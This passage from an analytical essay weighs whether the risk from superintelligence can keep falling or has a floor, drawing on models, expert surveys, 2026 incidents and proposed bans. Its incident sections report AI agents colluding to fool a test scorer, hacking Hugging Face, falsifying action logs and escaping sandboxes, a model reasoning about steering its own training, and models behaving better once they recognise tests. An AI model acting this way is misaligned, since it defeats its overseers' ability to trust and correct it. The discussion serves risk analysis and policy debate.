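People may also be unsure whether there is any hazard at all. Suppose a system is equally likely to be permanently stable or to carry a constant 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe. The risk over a century is 32 percent, and it stays below 50 percent over any period. After a century without a catastrophe, the probability that the system is stable would rise from 50 to 73 percent.

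Proving that control must fail requires showing that the total risk over time cannot stay low, not just that some risk always remains. Yampolskiy quotes this condition from Yudkowsky but does not prove that it holds. He argues that every safety patch adds new weaknesses and predicts that every safety mechanism will eventually fail. Even if both claims are true, the yearly risk could fall if people replaced each mechanism in time with a better one. But a system that became more capable every year might also become harder to control.

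In the extended version of Bostrom's model, a permanent hazard by itself justifies never launching superintelligence only if it reaches about 2.4 percent a year. Smaller hazards matter more to someone who counts future generations. If a launch permanently raised humanity's yearly chance of extinction from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, it would halve the number of years humanity could expect to survive, so each year would have to be at least twice as good to make up for it.

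Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion supports the claim that a hazard will persist, but does not show how large that hazard is. His policy advice has become stricter. In 2020 he suggested considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and wrote that people could make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. In 2026 he said on The Great Simplification that safety measures only buy time and that general superintelligence needs a permanent ban, although narrow tools, such as programs that predict how proteins fold, could continue. A permanent ban makes sense if the hazard can never fall far enough, but he has not shown that this is the case.

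### Machines that maintain themselves

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Ellen offer a reason why the hazard might rise. Their argument, "substrate-needs convergence", starts from the fact that machines and living things consist of different materials and so need different surroundings. It concerns machine ecosystems that can sustain themselves without people, according to the short statement in *Substrate Needs Convergence*. The steps are roughly these:

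1. Machines run the mines, chip factories and power stations, so they can make all their own parts without human help.
2. Parts wear out and software keeps learning, so the machinery never stays exactly the same.
3. Every part affects its surroundings in countless small ways. The system can track only some of these side effects, because its sensors are limited and its models have to be simpler than the world.
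4. Some of the effects it misses help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply. Those parts become more common, although neither people nor the system planned it.
5. Human bodies need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Electronic hardware tolerates much more, and making it takes great heat. As conditions shift to suit the machines, the Earth eventually becomes uninhabitable for people.

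For example, suppose one type of cooling plant happens to dry the air around it. Metal corrodes more slowly in dry air, so these plants outlast the others, and the air gets drier as they spread.

The conclusion does not follow if the system can correct such changes in time. *What if alignment is not enough*, Will Petillo's summary of the argument, therefore adds the premise that keeping the system to its goals takes more control than any system could have. Petillo leaves the proof to others. When a reader asked where to find it, a defender replied that people first have to understand the overall shape of the argument, which takes long conversations. Without a published proof that others can check, the premise remains a conjecture.

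Another reader objected that small errors need not grow. Engineers already keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups and running the systems well within their limits, the reader argued, and a superintelligence should be better at this. The defenders accept that error correction works well for stored data, and that it works in aircraft, whose software doesn't change constantly. But they think it gets harder at higher levels, where deciding whether a change is an error means predicting what it will do in the world. They add that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts, and that selection favours the errors that nobody catches.

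One defender cites Boeing, which had every reason to tighten its controls after two crashes of its 737 Max, but still let an aircraft leave the factory without the bolts that hold a door panel in place, and the panel came off in flight. The example shows that even strong controls can miss things, but not that failures must become more common. Engineers could investigate the accident and make the next one less likely, which is LeCun's point about recovery. Yampolskiy would answer that they could do this only because most people were still alive.

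Some critics argue that an aligned superintelligence powerful enough to dominate the world would foresee this process and prevent it. Selection needs parts that vary, multiply and compete. A dominant system could keep designs fixed, limit copying and remove any machine that began to spread, much as an immune system destroys many tumours. Landry and Ellen answer that the monitoring system is also made of parts with side effects. They argue that tracking the effects of one part takes many others, and that some effects may spread before the system has finished checking.

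The argument makes perfect monitoring look impossible, but keeping people alive may not require it. A system that cared about people could watch the air, the temperature and the food supply, all of which people already measure, and reverse any dangerous trend without knowing which parts had caused it. The argument is more worrying if the damage could be sudden, irreversible or of a kind nobody thought to measure.

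Another objection is that if alignment were bound to fail, an aligned superintelligence could work this out and shut itself down, like a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf and kills himself to protect his neighbours. A defender of the argument that control would fail replied that the alignment might not last that long, and that the system might also care about other things. If the system began aligned, however, it would need to stay aligned only long enough to decide. The objection is still a poor argument for launching a superintelligence, because people would benefit only for the short time before it shut down.

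Substrate-needs convergence is an argument for a continuing hazard that starts low and rises, not for a minimum launch risk. Ellen thinks the relevant period is hundreds of years. If a launch succeeded but everyone died 300 years later, the average person alive at launch could still expect about 270 more years in Bostrom's basic model. Launching would then be better than never launching at any launch risk below 85 percent. For humanity as a whole, 300 years is less than the 1,000 it could expect with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The argument therefore matters most to people who care about the distant future. It also gives them a reason to forbid self-sufficient machinery, which could be a narrower policy than forbidding superintelligence.

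### When selection favours helpful machines

Selection could favour AI systems that help people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing families of AI systems that can use resources either to help people or to copy themselves. Helping slows a family's growth in normal times. But systems that share the same software and hardware can all fail at once, and people may restore mainly those that have helped them. Families that give some help can therefore outgrow those that give none.

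Selection favours helpful systems only if people can tell which systems are helpful and the systems still need people to restore them. If people judge too inaccurately, selection favours no helpfulness at all. The same happens if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves, even if people judge perfectly. People may also stop judging, since it takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, including those who don't judge. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for humanity to survive.

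The result is a conditional version of Landry and Ellen's argument. In the model, machines that cannot restore themselves cannot drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs and the machines decline as well. That protection disappears if the machines can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao assume that systems which only copy themselves harm people, so their model is not evidence that such harm will occur. But it shows that a continuing hazard could depend on policy, particularly on whether people keep the machines dependent on them. Temporary restrictions might not be enough, because once they end, selection again favours whatever spreads best.

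### Why solving alignment once may not be enough

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, questions a different assumption, that people could solve alignment once and then safely resume AI development. He attributes this view to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and makes three claims against it.

He argues first that alignment has no fixed target. People want different things, their behaviour is an incomplete guide to their values, and those values change, partly because AI can change them. If people who use AI every day gradually come to accept machines making decisions for them, they will judge later systems by standards that earlier systems helped to create. Facts about the world change too. An AI might help a drug company with a harmless protein, but the same help would become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to use a closely related one.

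Others have proposed aligning AI with principles chosen by a fair process, which would not require everyone to agree on values. Großmann finds this more plausible but says that people would then have to agree on what is fair. His point is a good reason to distrust any final definition of human values, but preventing extinction does not require one, since nearly everyone opposes extinction. The lack of an agreed definition therefore does not support a high floor on risk or a continuing hazard without a further argument that disagreement about values would lead to catastrophe.

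He next claims that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. He accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-defined versions of the problem. But in general use, systems encounter situations their training did not cover, and even rare failures become common at scale. A system that fails once in a billion tasks and performs ten billion tasks a day fails ten times a day. This supports the claim of a continuing hazard if a single failure could be catastrophic or spread to other systems. Otherwise, it mainly means frequent accidents, which people can learn from.

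Finally, he argues that a society of individually aligned AIs might still be unsafe. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a set of written principles. The organisations achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He also describes a feedback loop in predictive policing, in which software sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the software then sends even more. He concedes that none of the experiments on groups of agents shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments are evidence that good behaviour in one system need not carry over to a group, but not that groups tend towards catastrophe.

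This too points to a continuing hazard, but postponing superintelligence would not remove all of the danger, because less capable systems can also interact badly. Großmann worries that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures that society already needs.

His claims are a problem for any ban that ends once somebody has solved alignment. The solution might work for one system, tested alone and judged by today's values, but fail after millions of copies had changed society. Suppose researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe at launch to 1 percent, the ban ends, and a risk of 1 percent a year remains. The chance of catastrophe within a century is then 64 percent. If the ban must last until someone can guarantee safety in every future society, it will probably never end.

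Großmann would rather have people monitor AI continuously and adapt their institutions as problems appear. Societies manage most technologies this way, and it could keep lowering the yearly risk. But it works only while people can still restrict or withdraw the systems, and with a superintelligence they might lose that ability before they noticed a problem.

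## Evidence on how fast the risk is falling

Nobody has measured the launch risk of a superintelligence, the rate at which preparation lowers it, or the level at which it might stop falling. No such system exists to test, and engineers could not find its failure rate through repeated trials, as they do with valves, because the first catastrophe would end the trials. They would need 59 launches in a row without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 5 percent. All the evidence is therefore indirect. Surveys show what informed people believe about the level of risk, while incidents and experiments with present systems give some idea of whether safety work is catching up with the problem.

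### What experts estimate

The best-known survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers used four versions of the question and got a median of 10 percent for one and 5 percent for the other three.

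More recent surveys cover milder outcomes. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

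For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and let them see one another's reasons. The experts estimated the risks they knew best, first assuming that governments and companies continued as they were, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective safety measures.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
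|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
| AI experts, 2025, existing practices | Misaligned AI causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | By 2030 | 17% (mean) |
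| AI experts, 2025, practical safety measures | The same | By 2030 | 9% (mean) |

A survey answer combines the chance that somebody builds superintelligence with the risk if they do, so none of these figures is a launch risk. Suppose a researcher answers 5 percent and thinks a launch is 50 percent likely. If a launch is the only way the catastrophe could happen, her answer implies a launch risk of 10 percent. Her figure also applies to the date when she expects the launch, after whatever preparation she expects by then.

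Her answer does limit what she can believe about a floor, because a floor cannot be higher than the risk at any date. If she expects a launch risk of 10 percent, she must expect a floor of 10 percent or less, on average. The 2026 survey's question covers an AI catastrophe that kills everyone within five years, so the median expert must see at most a 10 percent chance of one this century, even with rapid progress. (The question does not cover a slow extinction, or a takeover that leaves most people alive.) Few of the people surveyed can therefore believe the floor is close to 97 percent, the level that rules out a launch in Bostrom's basic model. Their estimates are still high enough to justify a long delay for someone who counts future generations and thinks that waiting would lower the risk.

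Other well-known people besides Yampolskiy also give much higher numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of more than 95 percent from Yudkowsky, more than 80 percent from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and 46 percent from Christiano. It also warns that many people give no time period and mean different things by "doom".

Forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, and their past accuracy does not show whom to believe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the risk this century at about 3 percent. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, put it at roughly a tenth of that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. Even if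 one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have been weak evidence about extinction risk, because skill at predicting the next three years may not extend to an unprecedented event.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reject such questions altogether. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a person can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something she expects to see next year.

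Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than people's do. He thinks the models probably repeat published human estimates, so the similarity of their answers adds little evidence.

The study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to estimating how much safety work helps. Experts estimated that practical measures would roughly halve the risk from misaligned AI, from 17 to 9 percent. But they were comparing two scenarios for the same five years, so their answers don't give a yearly rate of decline, and different experts may have imagined different measures. The remaining 9 percent is not a lower limit either, because nobody asked them what fifty years of research could achieve.

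### The argument from difficulty

Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher than most of these estimates and that present research hardly lowers it. They hold that people could align a superintelligence in principle, but not with anything like today's methods. Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute that Soares leads, give a short version of the case:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals into its code. The goals emerge in training, and nobody can read them from the finished system or set them directly.
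2. Developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into ignoring their restrictions, and models still lie or find unintended shortcuts to a high score, although their makers try to prevent it.
3. The hardest problems will probably appear only when a system is powerful enough that people could not recover from a failure.
4. The first attempt that matters therefore has to succeed, and engineers rarely get anything so complicated right the first time.

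Failures on the easier problems are evidence, but some count more than others. Developers usually lose little when someone tricks a chatbot, so that fault may persist because they have little reason to fix it. They have stronger reasons to stop models from cheating on programming tasks, since customers pay for working code, so their failure there is stronger evidence. The third step is the most open to criticism. If weaker systems have the same faults in milder form, people can practise on them and will have relevant experience before the first critical attempt.

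*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the book's argument as a hard case for its method of checking whether decision-makers understand a risk. It finds that a safety argument can draw on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rely on structural and theoretical support when uncertainty is extreme. Such support can be good enough to act on, but it cannot distinguish a 60 percent risk from a 95 percent one, and that difference matters in Bostrom's model.

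The argument also implies a different path for launch risk from the smooth declines in the models so far. The risk stays high for as long as developers use present methods, then drops when somebody finds a better one. A small extension of Bostrom's basic model shows what this does to the best policy. Suppose that each year brings a chance b of discovering a method that cuts the launch risk to 5 percent, and that people recognise the discovery and launch at once. The average person then has 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 expected years after the discovery. With a yearly death rate m₀ of 2.5 percent before it, waiting gives her

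(1 + 1,330b) / (m₀ + b)

expected years. If the risk with present methods is 95 percent, launching today gives her 70 years. Waiting for a discovery that has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year gives her about 613, even though she will probably die before it comes.

| Launch risk with present methods | Expected life if launched today | Waiting is better if the yearly chance of a discovery is above |
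|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 years | 0.06% |
| 80% | 280 years | 0.6% |
| 50% | 700 years | 2.6% |

As long as the yearly chance of discovering a solution stays the same, a year without one leaves the survivors facing the same choice as before. If waiting was right last year, it is right this year too. The best policy is then to wait until a solution is found, rather than until a set date. This holds even for people who care only about those now alive, and even though the risk can be reduced to a low level. This is a better argument for indefinite postponement than the claim that alignment is impossible, but it requires people to be able to recognize a real solution.

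### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI to examine the agents' messages and reasoning.

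OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that this was outside their assignment. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR assessed.

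This supports the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It also weakens the hope that separate AI systems will restrain one another, since one agent's misconduct gave others a reason to join in. But the agents were trying to get a passing score, not power over people, and investigators could later read much of their reasoning. Better isolation and working tests might have prevented the episode.

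*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. How fast the risk can fall depends on the cause. If it was a badly isolated test, engineers can fix it once and the fix will last. But if training itself teaches agents to pursue a score by any available means, more capable agents will do so more skilfully, and each repair will last only until they find a way around it.

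Before the attack, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from restricted environments or covered their tracks. The count does not establish a trend, however. People are giving agents far more work, so incidents could double even while the rate per task fell. Investigators also find more incidents when they look harder.

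In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its behaviour during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Training is the main way developers correct a model, so a model that learned to steer its own training would make every later correction less reliable. That would slow the decline in risk, and could stop it if no other method of correction worked. So far the behaviour is rare, and the goals appeared harmless.

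### When AI does the safety research

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that better models make safety research more productive. If so, past progress is a poor guide to future progress. An 80 percent risk that falls by 1 percent of its value each year takes about 276 years to reach 5 percent. If the rate of decline doubled every year, the risk would reach 5 percent in just over eight years.

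*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in August 2026, describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked as alignment researchers on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. AI systems that can do this work can run many experiments at once, so the risk from easily measured failures could fall quickly.

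Someone still has to decide which problems to measure. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with 92 pairs a score of 60 is hard to distinguish from luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. On this small test, newer models were no better at judging safety research.

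Poor judgement matters most when good ideas are rare. Suppose one proposal in ten would really make a superintelligence safe, and a judge gives the right verdict on 60 percent of proposals, good or bad. Only 14 percent of the proposals she approves would work. If she were right 77 percent of the time, 27 percent would. Comparing pairs is a different task from approving proposals one at a time, so these figures only illustrate the difficulty. But they show how generating many safety ideas with AI could give people more false solutions without making them much better at finding a real one.

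Faster research also wouldn't lower a floor on the risk. If the risk could never fall below 40 percent, the doubling in the example would bring it close to that level within a decade, after which it would barely fall further. Evidence that AI speeds up safety work is therefore good evidence against a slow decline but much weaker evidence against a floor.

### Why success on present models may not carry over

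Chen and colleagues chose failures that people can already define and score. A superintelligence could fail in ways that nobody has thought to test, or that no present model is capable of. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* illustrates the second possibility. It includes an assessment of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, for scheming, which means hiding its real aims from people. Apollo found it about as prone to scheming as other recent models, and unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe that way. That is reassuring about GPT-5.2, but partly because of the model's limits, which a superintelligence would not share.

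The failure rate measured in tests can also fall while the real rate does not. OpenAI reports that more capable models seem more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of risky situations and never recognises a test. Its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary use, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in them. Testers would see the failure rate drop from 10 percent to 1 percent and might conclude that the risk had fallen tenfold.

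Großmann cites a related effect that Deckenbach and colleagues found in an experiment. After they trained models on descriptions of safety tests, the models refused harmful requests more often in such tests. Großmann also cites work by Gao and colleagues on training a system hard to satisfy an imperfect measure of what its developers want. Performance on the real goal improves at first and then gets worse, but a developer who watched only the measure would see steady progress.

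Despite these doubts, some methods may still transfer. If a failure has an ordinary cause, such as a reward that favours flattery, a method that removes the cause may work in models of any size. Large models may also be easier to correct in some respects because they understand instructions better. However, a method that works on every model so far could stop working once a system can recognise and resist it, and tests on systems that cannot yet do so would give little warning.

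### Telling a floor from a slow decline

Even perfect measurements of launch risk would not quickly reveal whether it will keep falling or level off. The table shows three invented paths that all start at 80 percent and fall by 1.6 percentage points a year at first. In the first, the risk falls steadily by 2 percent of its value a year. In the second, progress keeps slowing but never stops. In the third, the risk levels off at 40 percent.

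| Years | Steady fall | Slowing fall, no floor | Floor at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 54% | 57% | 58% |
| 30 | 44% | 50% | 52% |
| 50 | 29% | 40% | 45% |
| 100 | 11% | 27% | 41% |

After 20 years, the three paths are still within five points of one another. The steady fall then separates from the other two. The slowing fall stays close to the floor for decades longer, though it would reach 5 percent after 750 years. Real estimates of launch risk differ by far more than these paths do, so nobody can tell from the overall risk whether there is a floor, at least not in time to inform a decision.

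Experiments on weaker systems could provide more evidence if researchers varied one thing at a time, starting by steadily increasing the safety work on a single model. If serious failures kept falling towards zero, that would count against a floor for that model. If failures levelled off despite more work, researchers could repeat the experiment on more capable models. The most worrying result would be a remaining failure rate that rose with each generation, say from 1 percent to 2 and then 4, because it would suggest a high floor for superintelligence. It would be encouraging if the remaining rate fell with each generation.

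Developers could also write down, before training each new model, how often they expect it to fail and which safety methods they expect to still work, since it is easy to explain a result afterwards. Correct predictions across several large jumps in ability would be some reason to trust an extrapolation to superintelligence. Repeated surprises would show that trends in existing models are a poor guide to the next one.

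Both kinds of evidence depend on honest test results. To check them, one group of researchers could deliberately build models with hidden faults and ask another group, who don't know which models are faulty, to find them. The share that slipped through would be an estimate of the share of unsafe systems that pass every test, which had no known value in the earlier calculation of what a high floor would require. If it rose as models became more capable, better test scores would mean less and less. (A fault that people plant may be easier to find than one that arises in training, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one.)

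An explanation would be more useful than any of these trends. The impossibility theorems do not provide one, because they concern worst cases rather than the systems that training produces. Someone who believes the risk has a floor would need to identify something in trained systems that resists every method of correction and show that it persists or grows with ability. Someone who expects the risk to keep falling would need to explain why a safety method works, in enough detail to say when it would fail.

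Without such an explanation, a long failure to find a safe method is evidence that none exists. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that a safe method has a 2 percent chance of turning up each year and that no such method exists. After 50 years without one, she should put the chance that it exists at 27 percent, and after 100 years at 12 percent. What she should do then depends on her values. In Bostrom's basic model, with a launch risk of 80 percent, she should give up after about 46 years and launch anyway, because the search no longer looks promising enough to be worth the deaths during the wait. If she refuses any risk above 5 percent, the same failed search is a reason to think that the wait may never end.

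## Who calls for a prohibition, and what each proposal demands

Someone who refuses any launch risk above 5 percent, and doubts that research will soon reduce the risk that far, needs other people to wait too. Proposals range from an open letter that asked companies to stop for six months to a bill with prison sentences and no end date. The table lists six demands, two of them from the same bill.

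| Proposal | What people may not do | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Train systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if companies refuse |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Develop superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Build or upgrade AI data centres in the US | A new act of Congress | US government |
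| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Develop or deploy superintelligence | Nothing | New federal department |
| The same bill | Develop the most advanced AI | New federal safety rules | New federal department |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Pass each agreed limit on ability | Evidence of sufficient safeguards | Not specified |

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It consists almost entirely of its signatories' call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports building it and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

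The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, put the number of signatories at more than 50,000 in its newsletter's account of the launch. The Future of Life Institute's page for the Statement showed 71,390 at one point. The early signatories Hardin lists include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They also include Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who once advised Donald Trump. The range of signatories shows that the worry is not limited to one party, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk, since most of them have no special knowledge of AI.

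The same institute organised the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk, Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". If the companies refused, governments were to impose a moratorium, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The letter concerned the next generation of models, so a company that complied would have had to stop work at once, but it could have resumed after six months regardless of what researchers had learned. The Statement, by contrast, has no end date, but it covers a kind of system that nobody had built, so a company could accept it and go on training larger models the next day.

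The Statement's main weakness is that it does not specify where a prohibition should start or who would decide that scientists agree. If AGI could produce superintelligence within months, as Scher and colleagues fear, a prohibition has to start well below superintelligence. The institute has a fair answer. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush, and a short text that people can sign for different reasons does that better than a draft law would.

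### What the polls measured

The institute released a national US poll with the Statement. In Hardin's summary, 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". In the same poll, 73 percent wanted robust regulation and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95 percent include everyone who had no opinion or preferred some milder change.

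The 64 percent figure is better evidence, but it shows support for postponement, not renunciation. A respondent could agree with the sentence while expecting scientists to settle the matter in two years, and we can't tell from her answer whether she would still agree if it took fifty.

A newer AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. The match with the earlier poll's figure is a coincidence. Many people who want slower development may not want a ban.

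### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was one of Sanders's reasons, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders had already tried a cruder method in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the halt continues until such a law expressly ends it. Congress could therefore vote to end the moratorium whether or not anyone had shown AI to be safe.

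The September bill targets the systems themselves. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, gives two tests for superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. A system meets the first if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

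The word "match" makes the first test much stricter than the usual definition of superintelligence, since a system that merely equalled people at many tasks would fail it. Three weeks later, the Associated Press described a higher threshold, in which the first test is whether the system exceeds human cognitive ability (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

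The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Work on the most advanced AI below that level would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval before deploying such systems. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

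Another clause extends the ban to systems that are not yet superintelligent. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and a company's purely internal use counts as deployment. The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

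The article's main objection is that the sponsors themselves say today's models can do both, so the leading companies would be breaking the law the day it took effect. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helps with the research. It is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating the research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The article also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) without defining it.

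The facts behind the main objection seem right, but a supporter can accept them. If automated research is the step that leads to superintelligence, a ban has to cover it, and some existing systems may already be too close. The sponsors therefore cannot present the bill as a ban on future technology only. They could let companies keep their models after removing the forbidden traits, which is roughly the job they give the new department. That might work for hacking, but it is hard to see how anyone could remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming in general.

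In November, Casar also called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. He said the prohibition would last until people have better control of the situation, which makes it conditional, unlike the permanent ban in the larger bill.

Cappelletti reported that the larger bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. Some employees of AI companies support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games".

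Sanders and Casar also say they want to hold companies to their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as each saying it would stop or pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The sponsors wrote on September 3 that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back this up.

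### Limits proposed by the companies

Two of those companies have since slowed down a little. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a test environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make it up. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

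These are short delays. Suppose the launch risk of a superintelligence is 80 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year. Six more weeks of preparation would reduce it to 79.5 percent. If the risk fell by 70 percent a year, as in Bostrom's "safety windfall", the same six weeks would reduce it to just under 70 percent. That reduction would be worthwhile, but the launch would still be far from safe.

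On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want companies to agree on limits to how far it may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

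Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary that takes the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right if each company judges its own safeguards. But if the judge were independent, a limit that rises only on good evidence would be a conditional prohibition, and it would never rise if the evidence never came.

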